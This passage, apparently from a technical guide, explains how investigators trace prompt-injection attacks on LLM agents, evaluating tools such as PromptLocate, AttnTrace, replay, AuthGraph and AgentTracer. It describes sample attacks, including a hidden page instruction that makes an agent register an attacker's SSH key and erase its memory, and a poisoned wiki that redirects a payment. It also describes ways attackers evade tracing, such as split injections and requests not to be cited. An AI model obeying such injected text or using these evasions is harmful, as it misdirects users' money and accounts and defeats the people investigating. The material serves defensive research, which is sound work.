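2. Find the segments that contain injected instructions. A specially trained detector examines the text from the beginning, and PromptLocate looks for the earliest segment at which the detector classifies everything so far as contaminated. It sets that segment aside and repeats the search on the rest.
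3. Find the data that accompanies the instructions. PromptLocate examines the segments after each instruction and checks whether they fit with the surrounding text.

Step 2 uses binary search. If the instruction is in the sixth of eight segments, the detector finds segments 1–4 clean, 1–6 contaminated and 1–5 clean, which identifies segment 6 in three checks.

Step 3 uses a small language model, GPT-2, to calculate a contextual inconsistency score. Let *S* be the clean text so far together with the user's instruction, *D* the suspected data and *L* the text that follows it:

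CIS = log P(*L* | *S*) − log P(*L* | *S*, *D*)

A positive score means the suspected data makes the following text less likely, so the data probably doesn't belong there. PromptLocate marks the shortest stretch of data that has a positive score and leaves behind text the detector classifies as clean.

Jia, Liu and colleagues tested PromptLocate on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They measured precision and recall in words, and measured the attack's success before and after removing the text that PromptLocate had marked:

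| AgentDojo setting | Precision | Recall | Attack success before | Attack success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 65% | 0% |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 54% | 6% |
| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 92% | 5% |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 23% | 6% |

On OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark of seven language tasks, PromptLocate's precision and recall were both at least 0.95. It took about 11 seconds per sample on an ordinary workstation GPU and 5.8 seconds on a faster one.

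In another test, which closely resembles an investigation, the researchers split an injection across three consecutive reviews and mixed them with seven real ones, for each of 30 products. When the trained detector examined each review separately, it missed 32% of the malicious reviews from one attack and 64% from another. PromptLocate's group search missed 2% and 4%, respectively, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the real reviews.

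PromptLocate is much less useful for false data because it relies on finding an injected instruction. Jia and colleagues accept that any method would struggle to locate plain misinformation. PromptLocate also seems to do poorly on long contexts. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran it on MuSiQue documents, an average of 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked were clean. They suspect the detector wasn't trained on long texts.

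The two approaches can be combined. In a test by Wang, Geng and colleagues, the detector DataSentinel, on which PromptLocate's detector is based, classified every clean long document as malicious. When AttnTrace first selected the three most influential passages and DataSentinel examined only those, the false alarm rate fell to 6%. In exchange, the combination missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

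### Attackers who try to evade attribution

An attacker who expects an investigation can write text that is harder to trace. Asking the model to cite its sources is the easiest tracing method to defeat. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o identified 88% of the planted false texts behind an answer, but only 50% when each text also contained a request not to cite it. On MS-MARCO, the share it identified fell from 78% to 37%.

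AttnTrace ranked the malicious text first every time when tested against an attack designed to avoid attention. The attack optimised 20 tokens at the beginning or end of the text so that the model would give the attacker's answer while attending to the text as little as possible. The attack succeeded in 94% to 98% of cases. However, the test used 50 questions, and each context contained one malicious text and ten clean ones. An agent's context may contain hundreds of texts, so the result may not apply to agents.

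Splitting the injection into pieces was more effective. With four pieces scattered through a document, AttnTrace's recall was between 0.77 and 0.87 when it reported five passages. Reporting ten raised this to between 0.88 and 0.98, but more than half of the reported passages were then innocent. RAGOrigin, which had matched or beaten AttnTrace on most ordinary attacks, found at most 37% of the malicious passages, because it scores each passage separately. (Current models resist this kind of split attack fairly well, so the researchers had to leave out the user's instruction to make it work.)

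Jia, Liu and colleagues tested PromptLocate against eight attacks designed to evade it. The most effective ones put the injected data before the instruction or mixed clean text into the data. PromptLocate still recovered most of the injected text, with an overlap score of at least 0.86 out of 1, and removing that text left the attacks with little effect. Several of the evasive attacks were also weaker than ordinary ones even before any text was removed.

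A determined attacker would probably avoid text that looks like an instruction. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that looks for the cause of each tool call, argues that detectors are brittle because attackers can disguise an instruction as part of a normal workflow. Its example, which contains no obvious injection wording, got past the PromptArmor filter. Replay is useful here because it doesn't depend on how the text is worded.

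### Replay

Replaying a single decision is fairly simple. Software sends the recorded context to the same model with the same sampling settings and records which tool call the model requests, but doesn't execute it, so no money moves. The investigator repeats this in three conditions:

- **Kept.** The context is identical to the original. This shows how often the model makes the same decision again.
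- **Removed.** The artifact is missing.
- **Replaced.** A harmless text of similar length takes the artifact's place.

Following the agent for several steps takes more work because it will call tools. The replay answers these calls with the recorded responses instead of running the tools again. If the agent makes a call that the original run never made, such as requesting a different wiki page, there is no recorded response, and the replay has to stop or continue in an isolated copy of the tools. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares replay methods and describes a cautious one that answers from cached responses and aborts when something goes wrong.

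The investigator should also start the replay at the first call that received the artifact, and leave out any reasoning the model wrote after reading it. By call 4 of the invoice run, the context contains both the wiki page and the model's own request to pay 9920, so removing the page from that call would still leave the number in the context.

#### A worked example

Suppose the invoice email gives the supplier's real account number, ending in 4471, while the wiki gives 9920. The mailbox search also returned a second email, from an unknown sender, which states that the wiki has the current payment details. The agent paid 9920. The investigator wants to know whether the second email led the agent to choose the wiki's number, and runs call 3 again 20 times in each condition:

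| Condition | Runs that paid 9920 | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second email kept | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64–95% |
| Second email removed | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| Second email replaced | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard range for the true share when the investigator has only a sample. For a share *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

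[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The model's rate of paying 9920 was 45 percentage points higher when the email was kept than when it was replaced. Combining the two Wilson intervals by Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval of 15 to 66 points for that difference. The interval excludes zero, so the email very probably made the model more likely to pay 9920.

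This still doesn't prove that the email caused the original payment. The model paid 9920 in 40% of runs with a harmless email in its place, so about eight of the 17 payments to 9920 with the email kept would have been expected anyway. The investigator can report that the email made the decision more likely, but can't say that the agent would have paid the right account without it.

Replay is often less informative about the source of a false value. If only the wiki page contains 9920, removing the page will almost certainly stop the payment to 9920, because the model can't guess the number. Replay is more useful for showing what the model does without the page. It may pay the account in the invoice email, or it may ask the user. If it asks, the false number also prevented a question that could have exposed the fraud.

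#### Sampling randomness

Twenty runs per condition are enough to detect only large effects. If the true shares were 50% and 40%, the investigator would need nearly 400 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Rare events are a bigger problem, because the model may have had only a small chance of taking the action under investigation. If an injection works 5% of the time, 20 runs with the artifact kept have a 36% chance of producing no attack. The investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once. At a success rate of 0.2%, about the lowest average reported for recent models, the investigator would need about 1,500. A replay in which the attack never recurs is therefore weak evidence that the artifact was harmless, especially with a recent model.

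Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but it hides how close the decision was. A model that would choose 9920 in 51% of ordinary runs may then choose it every time. If the model's token probabilities are available, the investigator can calculate the chance of a decision directly. This is harder for models that write out their reasoning first, because the probability of the tool call depends on the reasoning, which varies between runs.

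*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether replacing one of an agent's actions would have rescued a failed run, using simulated environments that always respond in the same way. Before changing anything, it re-executes the recorded actions and checks that every tool response matches the original byte for byte. It then measures the success rate with the replacement and subtracts the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent takes its original action again and continues with fresh samples. Without the placebo, a rerun that succeeded by luck would be counted as a repair.

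Some methods don't measure how faithfully their replays reproduce the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports that Causal Agent Replay gives intervals for its outcomes but no rate at which replayed actions match the recorded ones, and that it has been validated only on two synthetic models. REFLECT, which inserts a corrective message and runs the agent again, doesn't report how faithful its replays are either. An investigator should always state how often the model repeated the original decision in the kept condition. If it did so in only 1 of 20 runs, either the decision was unusual or the replay differs from the original.

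#### Retired model versions

Providers withdraw old models, sometimes before an investigation starts, which leaves only newer versions for the replays. Newer models tend to resist injections better, so if the new version ignores the artifact, the old one may still have obeyed it. A new version that obeys shows that the artifact can cause the action, although the old version might have behaved differently. It is safest to run the replays as soon as someone notices the incident. Operators of open-weight models can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of each version they use.

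#### Changes caused by a shorter context

Removing a long page also shortens the context and shifts the surrounding text, either of which can change the output. Wang, Geng and colleagues suspect that this is one reason methods based on output probabilities are less accurate. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that search in several steps, deletes one of ten retrieved documents, reruns the agent from that step, and attributes any difference to the deleted document alone. That attribution is sound only if the model's answers don't vary between runs, and it counts the effect of a shorter list as part of the document's effect.

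The replaced condition controls for length. In the worked example, payments to 9920 fell to 30% when the email was removed and 40% when it was replaced. The interval for that 10-point difference runs from −18 to 36 points, so there is no good evidence that length mattered.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. Harmless text that contains another account number, for example, could itself influence the payment. When an attacker has edited an existing page, the best replacement is the last clean version, because it differs only in the edit and so lets the investigator test the attacker's change rather than the whole page.

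### Cause and malice

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High single-text score | The text can produce the output by itself | Whether it did so alongside the other texts |
| High leave-one-out score | The output is less likely without the text | Whether the shorter context explains part of the drop |
| High Shapley or TracLLM score | The text makes the output more likely in some combinations | Whether removing it alone would have changed the decision |
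| High AttnTrace score | The model gave the text weight when it processed the output | Whether the output depended on the text |
| PromptLocate marks a passage | The passage resembles an injected instruction | Whether the model followed it |
| Decision changes under replay | The text made the decision more likely for that model | Whether the text was malicious |

A high attribution score doesn't prove that a piece of content changed the output. If the invoice email and the wiki page both give the correct account number, the model may attend strongly to the wiki page when it writes the payment request. Removing the page still wouldn't change the request, because the email also contains the number. The model's own knowledge can also explain an output. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest calculating the probability of the output with no context at all, since a high probability means that the model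 might have produced it anyway.

Replay gives much stronger evidence of cause, but it can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work, because agents read pages in order to act on them. If the wiki were the only source of the correct number, removing its page would change the payment just as much as removing the poisoned one. *AgentSentry* and *CausalArmor* (2026), defences that run while the agent is working, try to separate the two cases by comparing the influence of outside content with that of the user's request. CausalArmor flags a possible attack when outside text displaces the user's request as the main influence on a sensitive action.

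*AgentSentry* replaces the user's request with a fixed neutral text, leaves the tool response in place, and checks whether the action still occurs. An investigator can add this condition to the replay. If an instruction on the wiki page tells the agent to email the supplier list, the agent may well send it even without the user's request to pay an invoice. That would be good evidence that the instruction on the page, not the user's request, caused the action. The test would probably miss a false account number, because without the request the agent has no reason to pay anyone.

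The comparison can also produce false alarms. When a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, the document legitimately determines most of what the agent does. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) concerns cases like this, where causal signals make legitimate tool use look like an attack. Whether the text was authorised to direct the agent depends on what the user asked for and who was allowed to write to the source. For the wiki page, the investigator has to find out who changed the account number, whether that person had a reason to, and whether the supplier recognises the new account.

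## Reconstructing a chain of tool calls

Attribution scores and replay each test one decision, but an injected instruction can cause several decisions. The investigator often starts from the last one, because someone noticed it, and has to find the earlier ones among the agent's ordinary work.

### One instruction, several calls

Yao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a company's website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows it while continuing with the user's task, so the log mixes legitimate calls with four that the user never asked for:

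| Malicious call | Effect | Visible link to earlier data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `git_add_ssh_key` | Registers a key that the attacker controls | The key, if the release page contains it |
| `get_received_emails` | Reads the mailbox | None, because the call takes no arguments |
| `verify_github_account` | Confirms the account | Presumably something from an email |
| `clear_working_memory` | Erases the agent's working notes | None, because the call takes no arguments |

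(An SSH key is a credential that lets its holder connect to an account without a password.)

An investigator who starts from the erased memory and explains only the call that erased it might restore the notes but leave the attacker's key in place. If they traced the whole chain, they would also know to revoke the key and check what had happened in the repository since.

The four calls share a purpose but very little data. Yao and colleagues write such a log as a sequence ⟨*u*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, …⟩, in which the *u* calls serve the user's request and the *a* calls serve the attacker's. The investigator has to recover the *a* calls in order. Matching the calls by shared values fails because two of the four have no arguments in which a value could appear. Linking the calls in time order also fails because it joins each malicious call to whichever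 legitimate call came before it.

### Labels carried at run time

Some systems track untrusted content while the agent runs, so that nobody has to reconstruct its path later. They use information-flow control, a technique from ordinary software security. Every piece of data has a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from several pieces takes the most restrictive of their labels. The labels can also be sets of sources. An output *y* computed from inputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* then has the label:

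*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x<sub>n</sub>*)

This works well in an ordinary program, where most operations have only a few inputs, but a model call takes the whole context as input. In the invoice run, the payment request would have the label {user's request, invoice email, wiki page}, and everything the agent did afterwards would inherit all three. After 50 tool responses, every new call's label would list at least 50 sources.

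Researchers call this label creep. An investigator learns nothing from such a label that isn't already in the context record. With only two labels, the result is even less useful, because every call after the first outside tool response is labeled "untrusted" whether or not the run was poisoned.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes the same problem from the defender's side. In a basic design, one untrusted tool result taints the conversation history and restricts which tools the agent may call later. FIDES, the system the paper proposes, can instead store the result in a variable, which keeps its text out of the conversation. It does this only when adding the result would raise the context's security label, so the model still sees results that are safe to show. The model can inspect a stored result through constrained decoding, which limits the form of the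 answer, for example to yes or no.

The CaMeL defence fixes its steps in advance as a program written in a restricted subset of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of the call's data.

Both designs should give an investigator much better evidence than an ordinary log. If a program passes the wiki's account number to the payment tool and never uses the email for that argument, the number's label can name only the wiki page. But the operator must have chosen such a system before the incident, and it can make the agent slower and less able to complete its tasks. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, tested CaMeL with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed 53% of its tasks, compared with 79% without a defence, and took 49 seconds per task instead of 5.

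*Ghost in the Agent* tested how reliably a labelled path shows that untrusted content reached or influenced a tool call. Its benchmark, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive tool call, and in the other half it doesn't, although many of those runs contain both an untrusted source and a sensitive call. A baseline modelled on FIDES flagged 214 scenarios, 108 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.505, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

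The comparison may be unfair to FIDES. The researchers tested it against their own system on their own benchmark, and FIDES flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which could mean the setup was faulty. FIDES is also meant to stop forbidden flows, and a defence can tolerate false alarms that would be serious errors in an investigation. Still, the result is what one would expect from label creep, since a labelled path records exposure and not influence.

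### Graphs built from the log

Most investigators have only an ordinary log, so they have to infer how the calls are linked. Several research systems do this by building a graph of the run. AgentArmor, AuthGraph and ARGUS are run-time defences that use their graphs to decide whether to block a call. The same analysis can run on a saved log, but the success rates in their papers measure how many attacks they stopped, not whether they identified the right source.

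#### AgentArmor

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's run like a computer program and builds a dependency graph for it. The graph has separate nodes for each tool's name and its arguments. A language model reads the earlier prompts, tool responses and agent reasoning, and identifies which of them led to each call. When an agent emails a reminder, for example, the choice of the email tool may depend on the user's request, while the address depends on a contact list that the agent looked up. Trust labels spread only along these links, which should reduce label creep.

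AgentArmor also keeps a registry of effects that may not appear in a log. For instance, cloning a code repository creates a local folder, and the registry lets the graph connect that folder to the repository's address. This could help an investigator who finds malicious text in a local file and doesn't know how the file got there.

On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3% and the task completion rate from 73% to 72%. Its main weakness as evidence is that the model inferring the links also reads the attacker's text, which could mislead the model about what caused a call.

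#### AuthGraph

Wang, Li and Tian accept that injected text may mislead the model that builds the graph. Their system, AuthGraph, therefore compares that graph with a second one, which describes what the agent was authorised to do. A separate model derives the second graph from only the user's request and the list of available tools. This model receives no tool responses when it makes the initial plan, so injected text cannot influence that plan.

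In AuthGraph's example, a user wants a flight and a hotel for a conference, and a poisoned hotel listing contains a fake flight code. The authorisation graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. AuthGraph searches that tool's raw results, fails to find the code the agent used, and flags the booking. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1% and task completion from 79% to 76%. Without the check on where arguments came from, attacks succeeded 18% of the time.

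An investigator could build the initial authorisation graph long after an incident, since it needs only the request and the tool list. This is harder when the request leaves the plan open, such as "check my inbox and reply to urgent emails". AuthGraph then has to extend the plan using what the agent read, and it limits the damage by adding only tools from a list fixed in advance.

#### ARGUS

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides each tool response into spans and labels each one benign or anomalous. Before a tool call that changes something, it traces every argument back to the spans that support it. If some of the support is anomalous, it checks whether the benign spans alone would justify the same value.

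That check would also be useful after an incident. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and an attacker has added a request to the bill for a "service charge" payable to a second account. The original bill justifies the first payment but not the second. An anomalous label means only that ARGUS won't allow a span to justify an action, so a span with that label isn't necessarily an attack.

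Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks written to fit the surrounding task, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, but only to 25.0% when it treated every tool response as a single benign span. Most of the protection therefore comes from the labelling step, which relies on a language model's judgement. When attackers knew how ARGUS worked, the overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but the rate for attacks through messages between agents rose from 2.5% to 15.0%.

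#### NeuroTaint and Agent-BOM

NeuroTaint, the after-the-fact auditor in *Ghost in the Agent*, starts from a sensitive tool call and examines the untrusted sources that could have reached it, including any that passed through saved memory. It first checks the call's arguments for the source's content, using exact markers, shared wording and similar meaning. The markers are available only if the operator had NeuroTaint insert them during the run. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the source.

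This last step resembles replay, but the model only predicts what the agent would have done, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. NeuroTaint also replaces one source at a time, so it probably has the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out.

On TaintBench, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Most of its misses involved content that the agent had reworded, and most of its false alarms came from calls on the same subject as an untrusted source. Each finding pairs a source with a sensitive call, so the malicious calls in the SSH-key case would appear as separate findings. Any call that the operator hadn't listed as sensitive wouldn't appear.

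Yao and colleagues group Agent-BOM with methods that trace explicit dependencies backwards from the suspicious event. These methods can fail to trace past a call without arguments.

#### False data in these graphs

None of these graphs helps much with the false account number on the supplier's wiki. AgentArmor assumes that tools don't return false output. Wang, Li and Tian list the same gap among AuthGraph's limits, since a value from the expected source passes the check even if an attacker has poisoned that source. ARGUS would probably accept the number too, because nothing on the page conflicts with the task. NeuroTaint would correctly link the wiki page to the payment, but it would also link a page with the right number.

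### How AgentTracer works

Yao and colleagues designed AgentTracer for someone who has one suspicious call and a long log. It needs the user's requests, the tool records and the reasoning records, which contain the text the model wrote before each call about what it was going to do and why. It works in four steps:

1. Find the tool call that matches the anomalous event, and take the part of the log between that call and the nearest earlier user request.
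2. Build a graph of this part from the reasoning records and the successful tool calls.
3. Work out from the user's request what the agent was allowed to do, and mark every call that falls outside it.
4. Walk backwards from the anomalous event along the marked calls until no earlier one remains.

If several calls in the log match the event, AgentTracer starts with the most recent and moves to an older one only if it can't reconstruct an attack.

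#### The graph

The graph has one node for the user's request and one for each object that a successful call retrieved, created or changed, such as a web page or a registered key. Each edge is an operation, running from the object that led the agent to make the call to the object the call produced.

A language model extracts these relations from the reasoning records. For each planned call, it lists the sources *S* behind the decision, the intended operation *A* and the expected targets *T*. AgentTracer then looks for a matching successful call. If the agent wrote that the release page required a registered key, and the log contains a successful `git_add_ssh_key`, AgentTracer adds an edge from the page to the key. This lets it connect calls that share no data.

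It leaves out failed calls because they had no effect. An investigator should still read them separately, because a failed attempt to email a file to a stranger, for example, shows that the agent was following the attacker's instruction.

#### The authorised scope

A user's request rarely mentions every step needed to carry it out. AgentTracer divides the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 classes of operation, such as reading, sending or deleting a resource. It then uses a knowledge base to add the supporting operations that each class normally requires and the limits that apply to that class.

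One example in the paper is a request to check whether the payroll total in a spreadsheet exceeds $1 million and, if so, to summarise the file and send only the summary to an outside auditor. AgentTracer checks each call's action, target and constraints. For this request, the checks should give these results:

| Tool call | Failed check |
| --- | --- |
| Read the spreadsheet | None, because the summary requires it |
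| Send the summary to the auditor when the total is $1.2 million | None |
| Send the summary to the auditor when the total is $0.8 million | Constraint |
| Send the summary to a different address | Target |
| Delete the spreadsheet | Action |

A call is authorised if it passes every applicable check for at least one step of the request. Otherwise AgentTracer marks it as misaligned.

The user can also let a document supply missing details. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, that file may provide the payee and the amount. If the user asks it to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may provide the steps. If the manual then tells the agent to read a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet may supply data but not new steps, because the user's permission to provide steps covers only the manual.

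The same rule means that AgentTracer can't detect a false payee in the bill, because the user authorised the bill as the source of the payee. In the invoice run, it would have to classify the wiki as an authorised or unauthorised source of an account number. Either way, it would give the clean and poisoned runs the same label.

#### The backward walk

In the SSH-key example, the graph might look like this, with the misaligned operations in bold:

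user's request → download → release page → **add key** → registered key → **read emails** → emails → **verify account** → verified account → **clear memory** → erased memory

Another edge would run from the release page to the uploaded release, but AgentTracer would leave it unmarked because the user asked for the upload. The walk starts at the erased memory and follows the four marked edges back to the release page. It stops there because downloading from that page was authorised.

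The release page came from outside, so AgentTracer reports an injection. It lists the page as the source and gives the injection point as the log line where the page entered the context. The four marked operations, in order, form the attack chain. If the walk had ended at something that didn't come from outside, AgentTracer wouldn't have reported an injection, since the agent may have made a mistake.

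The method depends on the reasoning records linking the malicious calls to one another. If the records instead attributed each call directly to the release page, the graph would have four separate branches, and tracing back from the erased memory would lead to the page but miss the other three calls. After identifying the source, an investigator should therefore also check every other marked call that branches from it.

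### How well AgentTracer performed

Yao and colleagues built their test from successful attacks on agents in two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and marked the correct answers by hand. They mixed the attack logs with five months of normal activity from Codex, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. They then traced 300 randomly chosen attacks from each benchmark:

| Measure | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
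| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that AgentTracer recognised as injections | 98.67% | 96.00% |
| Injection points that it located at exactly the right log line | 93.33% | 95.00% |
| Malicious calls that it recovered (coverage) | 89.24% | 91.25% |
| Recovered calls that were malicious (precision) | 91.11% | 96.00% |

The results are strong, but the 9,000 background calls probably added less difficulty than one might expect from so many. After AgentTracer matches the anomalous event to a call, it ignores everything before the nearest user request, so the background calls mainly test that first match.

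Starting from that request could also make AgentTracer miss a page that the agent read for an earlier request. Such a page may still be in the context, but it would be outside the part of the log that AgentTracer examines.

#### The comparison with other methods

In a separate test, the researchers applied eight methods to the same 100 attacks, which averaged four malicious calls each. Codex and OpenClaw, two general-purpose agents, read the raw logs.

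| Method | Attacks recognised | Injection point correct | Coverage | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88.3% | 75.4% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
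| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48.0% | 91.4% |

AgentTracer locates the injection point more accurately than AgentArmor, the next best method, and the gap is too large to be due to sampling error. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 88–97% for AgentTracer and 67–83% for AgentArmor.

AgentArmor recovered more of the malicious calls, though, and AuthGraph recovered about as many as AgentTracer. If each incident involved a chain of four calls, AgentTracer would miss roughly one call in every two incidents, and that call could be the one that registered the attacker's key. AgentArmor would miss about half as many, but nearly half of the calls it reported would be benign. An investigator with time to check the extra calls by hand might reasonably prefer AgentArmor.

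A tool can recognise an attack and still misidentify where it entered. NeuroTaint recognised 98 of the 100 attacks, and nearly everything it put in a chain was malicious, but it named the wrong entry point in most cases.

The size of AgentTracer's lead is less certain than its existence. Yao and colleagues evaluated their own system, and they rebuilt competitors from published descriptions when the complete code wasn't available. For ARGUS, they used the core components that its developers had released. Several competitors were also tested on a task they weren't designed for. ARGUS, for example, normally audits only calls that change something, so it wouldn't normally check a call that reads the mailbox.

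Every method that needed a language model used deepseek-v4-flash, which makes the comparison more even, but AuthGraph originally used GPT-4o for its main components. A stronger model reading the raw logs might also do much better than Codex did here.

#### What each part contributes

The researchers then replaced parts of AgentTracer and tested each version on another 100 attacks:

| Version | Attacks recognised | Injection point correct | Coverage | Precision |
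| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 98% | 91% | 90.3% | 88.7% |
| Graph links each call to the next in time | 78% | 74% | 58.5% | 81.0% |
| A model judges directly whether each call fits the request | 79% | 64% | 57.0% | 77.9% |
| A model reads the whole history to choose what to examine | 97% | 89% | 87.3% | 85.5% |

Replacing the authorised scope hurt the results the most. This suggests that first writing down what the user allowed works better than asking a model whether a call looks suspicious. Investigators working by hand could also start by writing down what the user allowed. Reading the whole history hardly changed the results but took 31% more time and 51% more tokens.

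#### False alarms

All the attacks in these tests succeeded, so a method that always attributed the anomaly to an injection would have recognised all of them. A real investigator doesn't know in advance whether an injection occurred. The anomaly may instead come from a software fault, a badly worded request or an agent's own mistake.

Yao and colleagues partly addressed this with 100 injection-free logs from AgentDyn, which contained 394 operations. AgentTracer marked 38 of them as misaligned. Manual review found that 25 were real departures from the user's request and 13 were false alarms. AgentTracer therefore falsely flagged 3.52% of the 369 legitimate operations, which exclude the 25 real departures.

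At that rate, checking all 9,000 background calls would produce about 317 false alarms, so AgentTracer would be a poor tool for scanning a whole log. It works better when it starts from a known event, because a false alarm then matters only if it lies on a path between that event and an outside source.

But the researchers didn't run the backward walk on the injection-free logs, so the rate at which AgentTracer wrongly reports an injection is unknown. The 25 real departures are a reason for caution, because an agent can misread a web page that contains no injection and do something the user didn't ask for. The path could still lead back to that page, and AgentTracer would report an attack.

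### Reasoning records as evidence

AgentTracer uses the model's written reasoning to connect tool calls that share no data. Operators may not have that reasoning because, as Wang, Liu and colleagues point out, some cloud-based models don't expose it and some agents call tools without writing any. Yao and colleagues treat a version of AgentTracer that links calls by time as an indication of how well it works without reasoning records. That version located 74% of injection points, compared with 91% when reasoning was available, and recovered 58.5% of malicious calls, compared with 90.3%.

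The reasoning is also only a declared link, so it may not reflect the real decision. AgentTracer guards against this by discarding any relation that doesn't match a successful call. This check confirms that the agent made the call, but not that it did so for the stated reason.

Suppose the release page caused the agent to register the key, but the model wrote that the user's upload request required it. The call would still fail the authorisation check. But its edge would start from the user's request instead of the page, so the walk would end at the request and AgentTracer wouldn't report an injection. An attacker might be able to encourage this misattribution by wording the instruction as a routine part of the user's task.

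AuthGraph's graph includes the model's account of where information came from, but its checks rely instead on the recorded sequence of calls and the raw tool responses. This makes AuthGraph harder to mislead, but it can't trace a call to its cause unless the cause left a value in the call's arguments. AgentTracer's much better results suggest that reasoning records are usually accurate enough to be useful, at least in these benchmarks, where no attacker was trying to falsify them.

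An investigator can therefore use the model's reasoning to decide which calls might belong together, and then look for other evidence that they do. A key or an address that appears both on the page and in a call is stronger evidence than the model's explanation. For calls without arguments, replaying the decision with the page removed is probably the best available check.

### Activity outside the log

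AgentTracer assumes that the attacker can't alter the log. In the SSH-key example, the agent followed an instruction to erase its working memory, and the attack remained traceable only because that instruction didn't affect the log.

Even a complete log contains only what passed through the agent's tools. When an agent runs a script, the log may have one entry for the whole script, even though the script changes files, alters settings and contacts outside servers. Yao and colleagues suggest linking that entry to the computer's own records of file access and network activity. Without that link, the reconstructed chain leaves out what the script did.

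A chain can also begin before the current session's log, as it did with the April payment. When its backward walk ends at a saved object, AgentTracer can search older logs for the call that wrote the object and build a second graph from that call. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 cases and located more than 85% of the injection points. They describe the test as exploratory and leave it out of their main results. If 39 of the 45 were correct, the 95% interval would be about 74% to 94%, and the cases cover too few situations to show how the method would perform elsewhere.

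## Finding every affected session, action and record

The backward trace from the misdirected payment ends at its source, the wiki page with the false account number. Other sessions may have opened the same page, and some may have saved the number in files that later sessions used. The investigator has to find these sessions by tracing forward from the page to everything its content reached.

### The forward-tracing algorithm

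1. Start a set with the poisoned version of the artifact and every copy of it, such as a passage in a retrieval store.
2. Search the context records for every model call that received anything in the set.
3. Collect everything those calls wrote, including files, notes, store entries, database changes, scheduled tasks and messages to other agents.
4. Add these items to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round adds nothing new.

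Let *A<sub>k</sub>* be the set after *k* rounds, *E*(*A*) the calls whose context contained something in *A*, and *W*(*E*) everything those calls wrote. Then:

*A*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *A<sub>k</sub>* ∪ *W*(*E*(*A<sub>k</sub>*))

The process always ends because a log contains a finite number of writes. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines the affected part of an agent's memory in much the same way, as everything reachable from the bad item along links that record which items the agent used to produce others. It ignores links based on similar meaning, since two notes about the same supplier may be unrelated.

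The model's own output also counts as a write, because it stays in the context of the next call. Once one call in a run is exposed, the later calls in that run usually are too.

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) lists memories, retrieval stores, workspace files, databases and the state of connected applications as possible carriers of content between sessions. This list is a useful checklist for step 3. Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) studies agents that reload a memory file in every session and run tasks from a schedule, so the harm can continue after the attacker has gone.

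If the poison is in a memory file that the agent loads by default, every later session is exposed until someone removes the poison, so the trace may cover most of what the agent has done since the file was poisoned.

### Why the result is an upper bound

If the logs are complete, the trace finds every call that the page could have affected through the agent's records, along with many that it didn't affect. For example, if an agent opens the poisoned page only to look up a delivery day, the trace still adds everything the agent wrote in that session, and then every session that read any of it.

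Poisoned content can reach an agent without changing its decisions. In *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned memory, agents recalled the planted content in 76.1% of cases, but it shaped their decisions in only 53.7%. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), another such benchmark, agents performed or attempted the planted action in 546 of 1,200 runs (45.5%). Every model acted on the planted goal at least 60% of the time when it was closely related to the user's task, compared with 6% to 17% when it was unrelated. An investigator with hundreds of exposed calls could therefore start with those where the user's task was close to the subject of the poison.

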